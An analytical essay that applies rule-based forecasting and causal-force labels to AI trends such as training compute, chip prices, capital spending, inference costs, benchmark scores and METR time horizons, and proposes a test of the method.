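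The recent trend is a poor guide to future performance per dollar. This measure grew only 6 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Holt's method would have forecast near-stagnation if run in mid-2024 and continued doubling if run in late 2025. The forecaster should code the recent trend as unstable and measure the trend over at least one full generation of chips.

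### Capital spending

Epoch AI took capital spending figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from company filings. Their combined spending grew about 70 percent a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending for all of 2026 at nearly $700 billion.

Unmet demand is the main reason to expect more growth. Customers want more AI capacity than Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft can supply, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders it could not fill for lack of electricity, and that Oracle had $523 billion of contracted work still to deliver. The power shortage delays the use of new data centres, but it also gives companies a reason to spend on power.

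The main counterforce is a shortage of cash. The five companies' operating cash flow, which is the cash their businesses generate before any investment, grew only 23 percent a year. On these trends, their combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It would be 1.9 times cash flow two years after that date and seven times cash flow six years after it. Oracle's capital spending had already exceeded its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

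The companies can cover the gap for a while by borrowing, selling shares or using their reserves. Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. How long they can keep doing this depends on investors. S&P Global found that market analysts could not yet connect the spending to appreciable returns, and Axios, citing Bloomberg, links weaker demand for OpenAI's shares to its heavy spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

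A reasonable compromise is to label the series "growth" until 2028 and "unknown" after that. Companies have already committed to much of the building for the next two years, but no one knows whether investors will pay for about half of the building after that.

Dropping the trend altogether may be too cautious, even though the series has only about three years of data since the AI boom began and the rules had trouble beating the random walk on such short records. A cautious forecast for this market has already proved too low. Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the research firm Dell'Oro now expects worldwide data-centre capital spending to pass $1 trillion in 2026. A year earlier, Dell'Oro had expected spending to reach that level in 2029. Its figures put the 2024 total at about $460 billion, so the earlier forecast implied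 growth of about 17 percent a year, but spending grew 57 percent in 2025.

### The price of a fixed level of capability

The fourth series is the lowest price at which a customer can buy a given level of performance. The series starts when the first model reaches that level, and the price falls as cheaper models reach it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that this price was falling 13-fold a year.

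The rate depends heavily on the test. In an earlier analysis of six benchmarks, Epoch AI found declines from ninefold to 900-fold a year, with 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates by Erol of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for another.

The forces are clearly "decay", because chips give better value, developers get the same performance from smaller models, and companies compete on price. Better chips account for only a small part of the fall, a factor of about 1.5 a year out of 13.

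Compute shortages could slow the decline in prices, and the price of any one level of performance seems to fall more slowly as that level ages. Prices are usually per million *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. In Epoch AI's data, matching GPT-3 on a broad multiple-choice test cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021, $0.20 in December 2023 and $0.07 in October 2024. The price fell about 17-fold a year in the first two years but only 3.5-fold a year in the last ten months. This is one level on one test, but it is a good reason not to extend a new level's steep early decline far into the future.

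The price customers pay per token falls much more slowly, because many of them move to better models instead of buying the old performance at a lower price. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the price of cheap models halves every 1.10 years (a 1.9-fold decline per year) and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years (1.6-fold). Both series have the label "decay", but a forecaster who applied the 13-fold rate to a company's bill would be far off.

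| Series | Change per year | Data from | Horizon | Label | Main case for | Main case against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, leading language models | × 5 | 2020 | 3 years | Growth | Better models bring revenue | Limits on training time and chip supply |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips | × 1.49 | 2023 | 3 years | Growth | Each generation gives better value | Shortages let sellers raise prices |
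| Capital spending, five companies | × 1.7 | Mid-2023 | 2 years | Growth, then unknown | Demand exceeds supply | Spending outruns cash flow |
| Price of a fixed capability | ÷ 13 | First model at that level | 2 years | Decay | Smaller models, better chips, competition | Declines slow with age |

The forecast horizons are short because most of the records are short. The training series could support a longer forecast, but the limit on training time may change the series' growth rate within about a year.

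### How much the label changes the forecast

In all four series the trend agrees with the label, so the label's main effect is to remove the extra damping for unknown forces.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and the fitted line has an R-squared of 0.95, as in the earlier invented series. With a growth label, 96 percent of the trend remains in year 6. Since the trend is in logarithms, the growth factor for that year is 5 to the power 0.96, or 4.7. The table applies only the damping, not the rules for weighting and blending. The last column uses the 40 percent setting that Adya and colleagues chose for annual series in the M3-Competition.

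| Training compute | Growth | Unknown, 1992 rules | Unknown, M3 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth factor in year 3 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Growth factor in year 6 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Total growth over 3 years | 120-fold | 91-fold | 22-fold |
| Total growth over 6 years | 12,800-fold | 3,600-fold | 41-fold |

In the earlier example, which grew by about 4 percent a year, the year 6 forecasts with growth and unknown labels differed by only 3 percent. Here the growth forecast is 3.6 times the unknown forecast under the 1992 rules and more than 300 times the unknown forecast under the M3 rules. The two unknown forecasts differ by a factor of almost 90, so a forecaster who chooses that label has to decide which damping to use. The evidence for either damping value comes from series that grew much more slowly.

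The estimated growth rate matters about as much as the label. With a growth label, the six-year forecast is a 3,500-fold increase if annual growth is fourfold and a 37,000-fold increase if it is sixfold. These rates are the ends of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval. Uncertainty about the rate therefore changes the forecast by a factor of 11, more than switching the label from "growth" to "unknown" does under the 1992 rules.

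The label affects the forecast much less when a series grows more slowly and the horizon is shorter. If capital spending of $700 billion in 2026 grows 70 percent a year, the forecast for 2028 is $2.0 trillion with a growth label. With an unknown label, it is $1.95 trillion under the 1992 rules and $1.6 trillion under the M3 rules.

### Splitting spending into usage and price

Customers' spending on running AI models looks like a natural case for decomposition, because usage has growth forces and price has decay forces:

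spending = tokens used × price per token

*Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (Noren, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses. The average price Ramp's customers paid for a million tokens fell fourfold in a year. OpenAI's revenue, a rough stand-in for spending, grew 3.4-fold a year. If spending grew that fast while prices fell fourfold, token usage would have to grow 13.6-fold a year (3.4 × 4).

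If total spending is labelled "unknown" and the R-squared is 0.95, the 1992 rules give a forecast of 31-fold growth in three years, or 10-fold with the M3 damping. If usage and price are labelled separately, the forecast is that usage grows about 2,400-fold and the price falls about 62-fold, so spending grows 38-fold.

This split probably fails the most important of Collopy and Yokum's conditions, that the forecaster can predict each part better than the whole. The usage figure was calculated by multiplying the other two, not measured. Another indicator gives a very different figure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year. If usage grew at that rate while prices fell fourfold, spending would rise by only 15 percent. Companies know and sometimes report their revenue, so total spending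 is easier to track than usage.

Price and usage also affect each other. Axios describes the market as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of a resource when it gets cheaper that total spending rises. If prices fall faster than the forecaster expects, usage will probably be higher than expected, and the errors will partly cancel. But this link also makes it risky to damp only one of the two trends. If the forecaster halves the logarithmic trend in usage and leaves the price trend alone, the forecast will show usage growing 3.7-fold and spending shrinking by 8 percent each year.

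Spending on chips is a better candidate, because researchers have measured both parts:

chip spending = computing power bought ÷ computing power per dollar

The first part has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The second grew 45 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Dividing 2.5 by 1.45 gives 1.72, or growth of 72 percent a year, close to the 70 percent in the company filings. The match is partly luck, because capital spending also covers land, buildings and equipment that has nothing to do with AI.

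This split depends heavily on the start date. The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Collopy and Armstrong advise forecasters not to begin a shortened series at an extreme value, and the first quarter of 2023 is such a value. In Epoch AI's chip data, spending in that quarter was under $4 billion, compared with $22 billion a year later and $60 billion at the end of 2025. Spending grew 2.7-fold a year over the whole period, but 1.8-fold a year if the series starts in the first quarter of 2024.

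The filings already provide the total, so the split adds little accuracy to a forecast of chip spending. It is more useful for working out how much one part would have to change if another did. For example, if chips stopped improving, companies would have to increase their chip budgets 2.5-fold a year, instead of about 1.7-fold, to keep adding computing power at the present rate.

### The 2018 estimate of a 3.4-month doubling

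An older measurement of training compute shows that a forecaster can correctly label a series as growing and still make a large error. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017.

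OpenAI wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. It expected better chips and more parallel computing to push the figure up, and cost and physics to limit it eventually. The obvious label was "growth", which got the direction right. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2024) later measured growth of four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, whereas a 3.4-month doubling is 11.5-fold a year. Over six years, a 3.4-month doubling gives a 2.4-million-fold increase, while fivefold annual growth gives about 16,000-fold.

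The actual record was lower still. OpenAI's figures imply that AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Grok 4, nearly eight years later, took about 3,300 times as many. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted for that date by extending OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero, again assuming an R-squared of 0.95 and applying only damping.

| Forecast | Predicted growth, late 2017 to mid-2025 | Forecast ÷ actual |
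|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 1/3,300 |
| Trend without damping | 170 million-fold | 50,000 |
| Growth label | 100 million-fold | 30,000 |
| Unknown label, 1992 rules | 4 million-fold | 1,200 |
| Unknown label, M3 rules | 320-fold | 1/10 |

The random walk got the direction wrong but still came proportionally closer than the trend with a growth label. The heavily damped forecast was by far the best, though it was too low by a factor of ten.

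Heavy damping is not always the right choice for AI series. Epoch AI estimates that training compute among leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. A forecaster who started in 2020 with a growth label and a rate of 4.4-fold a year would have predicted about 6,000-fold growth over six years. With the M3 damping, the forecaster would have predicted 30-fold growth. This comparison somewhat favors the growth label, because Epoch AI estimated the 4.4-fold rate partly from data after 2020.

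The difference came from the growth rate. OpenAI's series began with a program that ran on two graphics cards and ended with an exceptionally large run. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the record grew only about 2.9-fold a year, well below the general trend, which suggests that AlphaGo Zero used far more computing power than was typical for its time. Rule 4, which deals with unusual last observations, would have lowered both the starting level and the recent trend.

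A simple budget check would also have exposed the problem. Within two months, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* what would happen if experiments kept growing so fast. OpenAI's own article included the numbers needed to answer this. The hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, their compute was growing roughly tenfold a year, and the world's total hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. Six years of tenfold growth would multiply compute by a million. Even if chips came to provide ten times as much compute per dollar, a $5 million cluster would become a $500 billion one, equal to half the world's annual hardware spending.

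Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and that this spending is growing fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year in 2029. If worldwide data-centre investment is $1 trillion in 2026 and grows 50 percent a year, it will be $3.4 trillion in 2029, and Anthropic's spending would equal about three quarters of it. "Growth" is still the right label for Anthropic's spending, but a forecaster should expect the fourfold rate to fall well before 2029.

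## Applying the procedure to AI benchmark scores and task lengths

No model can answer more than 100 percent of a test's questions correctly, so progress on a test has to slow near the top whatever the causal forces, even if computing power and spending keep growing for years. Collopy and Armstrong's rules allow only additive and multiplicative forms, and either one will eventually forecast an impossible score for a rising series. A forecaster can avoid this by transforming the scores before applying the rules, but the 1992 procedure doesn't include that step. Nobody appears to have tested the labels on AI benchmarks either, so the forecasts below are illustrations.

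### Scores with a ceiling

The standard transformation for percentages is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit = ln(share correct ÷ share wrong)

A score of 50 percent has odds of 1 and a logit of 0, while a score of 90 percent has odds of 9 and a logit of 2.2. Adding another 2.2 multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81, but raises the score only to 98.8 percent. The forecaster extends a straight line through the logits and converts the result back to a percentage, so the forecast approaches 100 percent without reaching it.

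*Humanity's Last Exam* tests reasoning across many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in a paper of the same name in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent for one of its models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The label is "growth" because developers are working to improve their models' reasoning and nothing obvious pushes scores down.

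The score rose by 66.2 points in 22 months, or 3.0 points a month. In logits it rose from −2.44 to 1.06, or 0.159 a month. Another twelve months at that rate would bring the logit to 2.96, which is a score of 95 percent.

| Functional form | Forecast passes 100 percent | Forecast for November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | After about 9 months | 110% |
| Multiplicative | After about 3 months | 250% |
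| Logit | Never | 95% |

Two points always fit a straight line, so they cannot show whether progress was steady or whether the logit is the right form. The conditions also differ, because the 2026 model used tools and the 2025 model did not. If tools account for 10 of the 74.2 points, the same calculation for models without tools gives 90 percent instead of 95.

The ceiling may also be lower than 100 percent, since some questions can have wrong answer keys. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor, because a model can guess. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with both problems in one of its indexes by measuring how far a score has moved from the floor to the ceiling. With a floor of 25 percent and a ceiling of 95, for example, a score of 60 is halfway and counts as 50 percent. If faulty questions limited *Humanity's Last Exam* to 90 percent, the forecast for November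 2027 would be 88 percent.

When a benchmark score is near its ceiling, the label hardly changes the forecast. With an R-squared of 0.95, as in the earlier examples, the forecast for two years ahead is 99.2 percent with a growth label. It is 98.3 percent with an unknown label and the heavy damping from the M3-Competition. But the second forecast implies about twice as many wrong answers (1.7 percent instead of 0.8 percent), which matters to a company that has to correct them.

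### The length of tasks that models complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no fixed ceiling, called the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR times experts on software tasks, or estimates the time when it has no reliable measurement, and runs the model six times on each task. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where that chance is 50 percent.

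The result is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The series is multiplicative, and METR fits a straight line to its logarithm. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. Without a slowdown in the data, small differences in the early figures would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A forecaster should therefore use the logit only when the ceiling is known.

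The horizon's growth rate depends on where the series starts. The table uses doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The longest horizon in that release was 5.3 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Start of the data | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast one year after 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
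| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. If a work week is 40 hours, the forecast from the trend since 2023 was almost right. The forecast from the longest record was half the actual figure, and the forecast from the shortest was more than double it. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of more than seven.

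This was only one outcome, and METR measured it on a new set of tasks, for which it mostly estimated the human times. It is still evidence for deleting some early years but not too many. Deleting everything before 2024 left too little data to measure a trend reliably.

Taking logarithms may not straighten this series completely. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of different lengths are for 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then increases almost steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023, with a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025,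 with one of about an hour. Some of the rapid growth measured from 2024 may come from the small rise in difficulty over that range.

The next table starts from 40 hours and applies the damping rules from the earlier examples.

| Trend and label | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend (196 days), growth | 150 hours | 520 hours |
| Recent trend (3.6 months), growth | 400 hours | 3,900 hours |
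| Recent trend, unknown, 1992 rules | 400 hours | 3,400 hours |
| Recent trend, unknown, M3 rules | 400 hours | 1,500 hours |

Two years ahead, the choice between the long-run and recent trends changes the forecast by a factor of more than seven. The choice of label changes it by a factor of 1.1 or 2.6, depending on the damping. The forecaster should therefore first decide which trend to trust.

Even a correct forecast might be less informative than it seems. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that people can usually divide a month-long software project into smaller tasks but can rarely divide an hour of debugging. If a model can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of such models might handle much larger projects, and a horizon of 3,900 hours would then be a poor measure of difficulty.

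METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Faisal cites calculations by Ramez Naam based on internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80 percent success rate, models managed real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart gave a figure 41 times as high for OpenAI and 33 times as high for Google.

The same update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. It also explains that reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply when nobody can check success quickly, which is a reason to label judgment tasks separately. "Growth" still seems right for them, since Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline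 above the bar" on designing evaluations, when every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But those grades only rank performance, so a forecaster cannot fit a trend to them.

### When progress speeds up

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

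The six causal-force labels cannot express acceleration. "Growth" describes a direction, so it applies equally to a series that rises by 15 points a year and one that rises by 29. Collopy and Armstrong's rules handle acceleration mainly through another feature, a changing basic trend. When a series has that feature, Rule 87 shifts weight in the long-range forecast from the fitted line, mostly to the random walk.

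dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the faster trend in METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. A line fitted to evenly spaced scores over the whole period would rise by about 20. Suppose both smoothing methods have caught up with the recent rate of 29, and the long-range weights start at 60 percent for the line and 40 for smoothing, as in Adya and Lusk's version.

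| Treatment of the basic trend | Random walk | Fitted line | Smoothing | Forecast trend per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded as steady | 0% | 75% | 25% | 22 |
| Coded as changing | 20% | 35% | 45% | 20 |
| Changing, with no weight for the random walk | 0% | 35% | 65% | 26 |

A forecaster who notices the acceleration and codes it correctly gets a lower long-range forecast than one who overlooks it. The faster gains still raise the forecast above the old rate of 15, because they affect both the line and the smoothing methods. But the rule treats a trend that has sped up the same as one that has slowed down.

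With these starting weights, coding the trend as changing lowers the forecast unless the recent trend is more than twice as steep as the fitted line. The starting weights printed in 1992 give the same pattern, with a trend of 26 for a steady series and 24 for a changing one.

Over the horizons that suit AI data, the loss is small. Rule 87 affects only the long-range model, which has a third of the weight in year 3. Before damping, the index would gain about 74 points in three years if the forecaster coded the trend as changing and 77 if steady. Extending the recent trend would give 87. Also coding the recent trend as unstable would move a further 20 points of weight to the random walk in both models and lower the forecast much more.

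There are good reasons to be cautious about the acceleration. METR's estimate of it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the data, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Part of the increase could also be a one-time jump. dprkay finds that the data fit well if scores jumped when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then grew 1.63 times as fast as before. Such a jump can inflate the trend that a smoothing method estimates. If a score normally gains 15 points a year and jumps once by 10, it gains 25 that year, and Holt's method will add part of the extra 10 to the gain it forecasts for every future year.

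In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the data on public models alone could support a single jump with no change in the rate. He argues that METR's data on unreleased models rule this out.

An earlier speed-up may also have had a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, attributes the faster growth to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning. That training's share of computing budgets can't keep rising so fast once it is sizable, so the essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update shows little sign of a slowdown so far.

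Forecasters have also overestimated accelerations. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 was released that month, and its time horizon was a little over 2 hours. Progress did accelerate, to about 50 percent faster than the historical rate.

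The case against rule 87 is that it gives weight to the random walk, a forecast of no change, even when both the old and the new trends point up. If the process has changed, a line through the whole history is a poor guide, and the forecaster should reduce its weight. Moving that weight to the random walk is sensible when the forecaster doesn't know why the trend changed or which way it will go next.

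METR guesses that AI's contribution to research at Anthropic accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration there, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If better models speed up the work on their successors, this cause grows stronger as the series rises.

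An experiment gives this explanation some support. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer Claude model and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot on one well-defined task, and models are weaker at deciding what to work on, which is also part of research.

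METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

Cotra's own forecast shows how caution can lead to an underestimate. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a middle 60 percent range of 15 to 40 hours. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised that figure slightly in case growth had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in March she raised her guess to over 100 hours. A 40-hour work week is at the top of her first range and well below her second guess, so she was first too cautious and then, at least as of November, too bold.

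A reasonable amendment to rule 87 would apply when the forecaster can name the cause of the acceleration and expects it to last through the forecast horizon. The rule would still cut the fitted line's weight, but would give the freed weight to the smoothing methods. The trend in the example would then be 26 instead of 20. If the cause is unknown or temporary, the rule should stay as it is. No one has tested this amendment, and it would do harm if forecasters found it too easy to name causes after the fact.

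### Records, retired tests and short histories

Many AI series list only record-breaking results. In Epoch AI's capabilities index, for instance, the records among models not trained to reason step by step rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 130.0, 132.7, 134.3, 135.2 and 135.8 by February 2025. Such a series leaves out any model that scores below the record, so it cannot fall, though it can stay flat.

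Causal-force labels have little chance to help with a series of records, because they matter most when they contradict the trend. A line fitted to such a series cannot slope down, so it can never contradict a growth label. Holt's method could overshoot after a jump and briefly produce a downward trend, but that would be an error rather than a real decline.

Records also preserve lucky measurements. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes confidence intervals that often extend a factor of two in each direction. Suppose a model with a true horizon of 10 hours is measured at 20 hours, and a better model with a true horizon of 16 hours is then measured at 16. The second model sets no record, so progress appears to have stopped.

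One remedy is to follow every main release from a fixed group of companies, including releases that score worse than their predecessors. Epoch AI checked its study of acceleration against such a series, and its main conclusions held. Doing the same with METR's data would take more work, because METR does not measure every model. Its list of recent models without results has included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

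Benchmarks also fall out of use. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was once a standard test of coding. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, dated September 2026, OpenAI declared in February that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A forecaster using that series would have had trouble scoring a forecast for 2027, and part of the past rise in scores may have come from memorised answers.

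*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that nobody can forecast how the models of 2035 will score on benchmarks that would challenge them, because those benchmarks do not exist yet. METR's measure is meant to avoid this problem by putting tests of different difficulty on one scale, but it also needs new tasks as models improve. On METR's older task set, Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR called any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

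Changing the set of tasks can change the estimates for past models. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its task-length estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models were largely the same. That difference alone more than doubles a two-year forecast.

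Uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks affects the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and guessed times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A forecaster can therefore trust the growth rate within one set of tasks more than the horizon lengths, and needs to measure some of the same models on two sets before joining them.

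The histories are also very short. The series behind Collopy and Armstrong's rules had a median length of 21 years. METR's series covers about seven, the Anthropic index less than three, and *Humanity's Last Exam* less than two. Collopy and Armstrong found it hard to improve on the random walk with fewer than eight annual observations, but for METR's series the random walk would have forecast no change from 5.3 hours.

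Quarterly or monthly figures add observations but little evidence from different conditions. Seven years of monthly data still contain only one arrival of models trained to reason step by step, and no long slump in AI investment. METR's January estimates also cover only 14 models, of which 11 set records, so most months would repeat the previous figure.

### A fair test of the labels

Epoch AI's study of acceleration is the closest precedent for a test. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data on four measures of AI capability and compared their forecasts for the following six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. On three of the measures, the most accurate forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and earlier models, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. On the fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks with tight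 limits on attempts and tools, a single straight line was most accurate.

The study shows that a forecaster who ignored the acceleration would have done worse on three measures. It did not test whether damping would have done worse still, because none of the eight curves could slow down, and the slowest was a straight line. The study also had no causal-force labels, and Epoch AI already knew about reasoning models when it chose to give them a separate line.

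A test of the labels should begin with forecasts of results that do not exist yet, because everyone now knows that most AI scores rose. At least two people would label each series from a written description, without seeing the plot, and publish the dated labels before the first forecast. They would also record whether they knew the cause of any recent change in the trend, so that the amendment to rule 87 could be tested. Past data could be used only to settle the ambiguities in the rules.

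The choice of series matters as much as the dates. If every series has a growth label, the test cannot separate knowledge of causes from general optimism. The organisers should include series that may fall or change direction, such as error rates, prices, scores on neglected tasks, and the lead of the best closed model over the best open one. They should use all the main releases, not just those that set records.

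They could then run these methods on each series:

| Method | What the comparison with the labelled rules would measure |
|---|---|
| Rules with every label "unknown" | The value of the labels |
| Rules with every label "growth" | Whether labels add more than optimism |
| Damped-trend smoothing | Whether damping estimated from the data does as well as judgment |
| Holt's method without damping | Whether damping helps when growth is fast |
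| Random walk | How much any trend helps |

The test needs several starting dates because a single one could fall just before a jump. The organisers might make new forecasts every quarter for two years, at horizons of six, twelve and twenty-four months. Those forecasts would overlap heavily, so the organisers should average the errors within each series and count each series as one observation. With 36 independent series, one method would have to win on at least 24 for luck to be an unlikely explanation. Benchmarks that test similar skills rise together, so their series aren't independent and the test would need more than 36.

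Forecasters should measure errors on a log scale for task lengths and on a logit scale for scores. If the actual score is 98 percent, a forecast of 96 percent has a percentage error of only 2 percent, although it implies twice as many wrong answers.

The organisers also need a rule for benchmarks on which models approach the maximum score. If they drop these series, they remove the cases in which growth slowed, and undamped forecasts will look more accurate than they were. They should keep running new models on the old questions until the last forecast can be checked, or agree beforehand on a successor benchmark and test several models on both. If the forecasts were made in January 2027, the first six-month errors would be available that July, and the two-year errors, where labels should matter most, in January 2029.
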